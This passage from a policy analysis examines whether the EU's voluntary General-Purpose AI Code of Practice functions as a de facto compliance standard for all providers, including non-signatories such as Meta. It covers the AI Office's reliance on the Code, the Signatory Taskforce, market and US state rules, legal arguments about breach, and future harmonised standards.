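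## Whether the Code has become the standard for every provider

The Code is voluntary, but people who work with it often describe it as the normal way to comply. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, calls the Code the "default and straightforward means" of demonstrating compliance. That description still leaves room for other methods. The stronger claim is that the Code has become the standard for everyone, including companies that refused to sign it.

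The claim that the Code has become the standard for every provider could mean that the AI Office uses it as a reference point when judging any provider, that customers and other governments expect companies to follow it, or that a court treats a departure from it as a breach of the Act. The AI Office could rely heavily on the Code even if no customer cared about it. Only a court ruling of that kind would make the Code binding in effect.

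### The AI Office's reference point

There is good evidence that the AI Office uses the Code as its reference point. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's in a gap analysis. A company can organise its explanation differently, but the official who reads it will still know the Code's measures better than the company's own.

Prović (2025) writes in *From Code to Compliance* that the Code "reveals how the Commission will likely interpret the Act's requirements". Prović works at the AI Office, so the brief is a useful indication of how someone there sees the Code, though the views are personal and not the Commission's.

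Mätzler's remark that the AI Office expects companies outside the Code to comply with its three chapters "another way" also suggests that the Code has become the standard for every provider. But this is one adviser's paraphrase, and the Commission's own Guidelines are better evidence.

The scientific panel that advises the AI Office has divided its early work along much the same lines as the Code. On 23 November 2026, its members discussed evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These subjects include all four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. The panel could have chosen them without the Code, since the Act's recitals mention several of the same dangers. But a company that leaves out manipulation,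 as Meta does in its public framework, will still face officials and advisers who treat it as a main risk.

The Code matters most for Article 55, where an official will find far more guidance in the Code's Safety and Security chapter than in the Act. It matters less where the Act is already specific, as it is on documentation.

### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office also discusses with the Code's signatories how to apply it, through the Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. The taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The AI Office has to convene it only once a year (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*), but it had met four times by 17 July.

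Membership in the group is optional, and most signatories have joined, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The European Commission publishes the full list of members in the Vademecum, along with the group's rules of procedure. xAI signed only one chapter of the Code, which presumably made it eligible to join, but its membership is unconfirmed. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it can't join.

At the fourth meeting, the AI Office explained how it interprets parts of the safety chapter. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider releasing a less safe model if its competitors are already doing so. The Office told signatories that they could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards. It also explained that studying how people use a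 model can count towards monitoring after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Office thinks this information complements tests run before release.

Article 55 does not mention competitors. A non-signatory with a marginal-risk clause would still be wise to follow the AI Office's interpretation, because officials are unlikely to give it more freedom than they give signatories. The company can learn that interpretation from the public meeting summaries, but these omit commercially confidential details.

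The Taskforce may also comment on guidance that the AI Office is preparing. Werner notes that this does not replace public consultation, so Meta could still respond. But Google could influence a document before Meta saw it, and the AI Office might later use that document to assess both companies.

### The report on Commitment 8

The most detailed official interpretation of the Code so far is the European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8, which concerns responsibility for systemic risk within a company. Under Measure 8.1, signatories must allocate four responsibilities:

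- overseeing how the company manages systemic risk;
- owning the risks, which means managing them from day to day;
- supporting and monitoring that work;
- providing assurance that the company's processes are adequate.

Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture.

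The European Commission interprets these measures the way lawyers interpret legislation. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each measure. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. It then draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to produce recommendations and a checklist.

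This treatment is unusual for a voluntary document and makes the Code look more like law than it is. The Commission writes that Measure 8.1 "requires providers" to allocate the four responsibilities, although only signatories have promised to do so.

For a company outside the Code, the legal effect is small. Article 55 does not prescribe how companies must divide responsibility for risk, and recital 114 mentions accountability and governance processes only as an example of good risk management. A non-signatory could put one executive in charge of systemic risk and hire an outside auditor to check the work. But it would need to explain who would notice a serious mistake by the executive between audits, since the checklist gives officials an obvious reason to ask.

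The Code can also change without a non-signatory's agreement. According to the European Commission, the AI Office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts or update the text as technology and risks develop. A non-signatory would then have to revise any gap analysis based on the old version.

Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, propose several changes for the next review, which they expect by 2027. They want signatories to send the AI Office interim model reports before release, and they want the copyright measures to cover data that companies obtain by means other than web crawling, such as data from connected devices. If the AI Office adopted these proposals, a non-signatory could immediately have new gaps against the Code, with no change in its practices or legal duties.

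### What customers and other governments expect

There is much less evidence that the market expects companies to follow the Code. A bank that buys access to a model could easily require its supplier to remain a signatory, or to answer technical questions within the Code's 14-day limit. A city could award signatories extra points in a tender. Terms like these would put pressure on Meta whatever the AI Office did. But commercial contracts are usually confidential, and no well-known tender or standard contract requires a supplier to sign.

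Customers also have less reason to insist that a provider sign the Code because the law itself divides responsibility among several kinds of company. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes companies that provide a foundation model from those that fine-tune it, integrate it into a product or deploy it. Unless the open-source exemption applies, a company integrating a model into its product is entitled to information about the model whether or not the provider has signed.

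The list of signatories also suggests that commercial pressure to sign has been weak. None of the big developers that stayed outside the Code in 2025 had signed by September 2026, and at least one probably would have if large customers had insisted on it.

Companies' own documents are more informative, but most of those that refer to the Code, such as the OpenAI outline that Daws reported and xAI's risk framework, come from companies that had already promised to follow the measures in question.

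The best example of the Code influencing a provider beyond what it signed is xAI's training-content summary. xAI refused to sign the Copyright chapter, but in the summary it borrows the chapter's wording on piracy websites without adopting the full commitment.

A provider's practices can closely resemble those in the Code without being based on it. Prović points out that the safety chapter builds on frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, and on commitments that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. If Meta tests a model for cyber risks and sets limits in advance, it may be continuing a practice older than the Code.

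The copyright measures are a clearer test of the Code's influence, because they reflect specific EU law and have no equivalent in the international commitments. If a company outside the Code set up a complaints procedure like the one in Measure 1.5, that would be much better evidence of this influence than another safety framework.

US states have written their own rules. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. A company could cite the Code in that description, but the law does not name it. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It was due to take effect in January 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how it affects companies' behaviour.

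Incident-reporting deadlines show how much the rules still differ. New York requires reports within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code's deadlines range from 2 to 15 days. A developer active in all three places may well write one procedure around the shortest deadline for each kind of incident. The Code would then set its deadline for reporting a power cut, and American law might set the others.

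Companies can also point to a federal alternative, the White House's joint commitment, which Meta and xAI signed. Large AI companies increasingly follow some of the same practices, such as publishing a safety framework and testing for the most serious risks. The Code is one detailed version of those practices, and the evidence does not show that the market prefers it to the others.

### Whether departing from the Code can be a breach

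Article 101 does not list departing from the Code as a ground for a fine, so on the text alone the Code is not a legal test of breach.

A comparison with the Digital Services Act supports this. Under recital 104 of that Act, if a platform refuses to take part in a code of conduct without proper explanation, the Commission may count the refusal against it when deciding whether it has broken the law. The AI Act has no equivalent, and under its recital 117 providers may "choose not to rely" on a code. Parliament and Council had adopted the rule for platforms less than two years earlier, so they could have copied it. The difference is easy to overlook because, as Werner notes, the Signatory Taskforce resembles the one for the EU's disinformation code, which is linked to the Digital Services Act.

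The reply is that Article 55 is so vague that officials and judges will use the Code to decide what it requires. They could do this without claiming that the Code is binding. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. Suppose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all give independent evaluators access to their models, as the Code normally requires. The Commission could argue that this has become the state of the art and that a company relying only on its own staff does not meet it.

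That argument could succeed in some cases, but the company could answer it. The company could show that its own testers had found the same weaknesses outsiders would have found, and it could point out that Annex XI allows for internal testing. The Code would be evidence about good practice, but the judges would still have to decide what the Act requires.

The Commission has accepted the Code's measures as adequate, so under the principle of equal treatment it could hardly reject an identical measure because the provider using it had not signed. Carrying out the Code's measures properly is therefore very likely to be enough for any provider, but this does not mean that every provider must carry them out.

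*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis of an earlier draft of the Code, calls it "uniquely embedded" in the enforcement system because the Commission considers commitments made in a code when it sets a fine. This gives the Code more legal weight than ordinary guidance. But the rule does little to make the Code a standard for non-signatories, who have made no commitments for the Commission to consider.

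People often blur the distinction between the Act and the Code in public debate. In their open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and others asked for both to be "fully enforced", according to Uuk's summary, although the Commission has to base any fine on the Act.

The Commission has not announced accepting or rejecting any company's alternative means, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on these arguments. The first contested decision may well concern a signatory such as OpenAI, but its reasoning would matter to Meta too. If the Commission explained the breach by reference to Article 55, other companies could still argue that their own methods satisfied that article. But if it mainly listed the Code's measures that the signatory had missed, they would find it much harder to argue that those measures were optional.

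### A voluntary code with compulsory effects

Critics exaggerate when they say the Commission is making the voluntary Code compulsory without legislation. Bertuzzi reported that when the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign. But Meta refused to sign and has since released new models in the EU, and the Commission has not fined anyone.

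Others worried that companies had too much influence over the Code. *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (Bryson, 2025) describes a concern that the drafting process was a "Trojan Horse" in which inexperienced regulators, many with past or present ties to companies opposed to EU digital rules, were bypassing the EU's legitimate procedures.

The complaint about procedure has some substance. Torchio and Goodger point out that a 2012 regulation governs how the EU develops standards, but no comparable law governs how it drafts codes of practice. Article 56 deals with what a code should cover and leaves most of the procedure to the Commission. Torchio and Goodger cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. Experts in the working groups also complained that the process became less transparent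 in its last months. Torchio and Goodger still conclude that the Commission mostly managed the drafting skilfully.

The Omnibus ended the Commission's power to give a code general validity. This also removed a possible safeguard, because a committee of member-state representatives would have voted before the Commission could use that power. The AI Office can use the Code as its main reference point without such a vote, although member states had some say in the present Code through the AI Board.

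The best answer to the objection is that companies need to know what the AI Office will compare them with. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes drafting codes under Article 56 as co-regulation, in which public authorities and private parties share the work of writing rules. Prović explains that Parliament and Council chose this method because detailed rules in the Act could have been out of date before anyone applied them. If the AI Office set the Code aside, it would still have to decide what "adequate" means. A published benchmark is fairer, even to companies that dislike it, because they might otherwise learn the criteria only when the Office rejected their measures.

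This answer justifies using the Code to decide which questions to ask, but not treating every difference from it as a failing, particularly when the company is unlike those the drafters had in mind. According to Prović, the drafters expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time, but about 33 models already exceeded the threshold of 10^25 operations in July 2025. The figures are not directly comparable, because one provider can have several models. Still, smaller developers will cross a fixed threshold as computing power becomes cheaper. A company with 60 employees may not need to divide responsibility for risk in the same way as Google.

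The AI Office could weaken the objection considerably by publishing anonymised examples of alternatives it has accepted. Companies now have a detailed account of the Code's method but no official example of any other, so a cautious lawyer will advise a client to copy the Code even if the AI Office is willing to accept other methods.

### What a harmonised standard would change

A harmonised standard would give companies outside the Code a stronger alternative, because a provider that followed it would have a presumption of conformity. Neither Google nor Meta has that presumption now.

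The procedure is more formal than the Code's. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write the standard, then decides whether to publish its reference in the Official Journal. Meta could take part in the drafting through national standards bodies without signing anything. But the process is not necessarily more open to the public. Prović notes that standards bodies usually allow only limited public input and their participation fees can exclude smaller organisations.

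A harmonised standard would also have a clearer place in EU law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about building materials, the Court of Justice held that such a standard forms part of EU law and that the Court can therefore interpret it, whereas the Code has no comparable status.

It is unclear whether signatories could still rely on the Code once a harmonised standard is published. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". On a strict reading, Google could then no longer use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the duties the standard covered. It would have to follow the standard or show alternative adequate means, as Meta must do today. However, the next part of each paragraph supports the opposite reading, because it still treats adherence to a code as an alternative to following a standard. The Commission could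 avoid much of the difficulty by explaining in advance how signatories should move from the Code to the standard.

A standard might not differ much from the Code in content. Torchio and Goodger call the Code a "testing ground" for the Act's standards, and the people who write a standard will have little other material as detailed. Measures that Meta rejected in 2025 could therefore return in a document with greater legal weight.

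The Commission has not published the reference of any harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Torchio and Goodger wrote in September 2025 that CEN and CENELEC would need up to three years to develop the Act's technical standards, which could take them to September 2028 even if they had started that month. The two bodies have so far concentrated on high-risk AI systems, and delays in that work helped to persuade Parliament and Council to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The Code is likely to remain the main benchmark for general-purpose models for at least another year or two.

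If the standards bodies fail to produce a satisfactory standard, the Commission could adopt common specifications under Article 41. Any alternative would have to be at least equivalent, so the specifications would come much closer than the Code to a compulsory standard for every provider. But the Commission would need an implementing act, which the member states would vote on.
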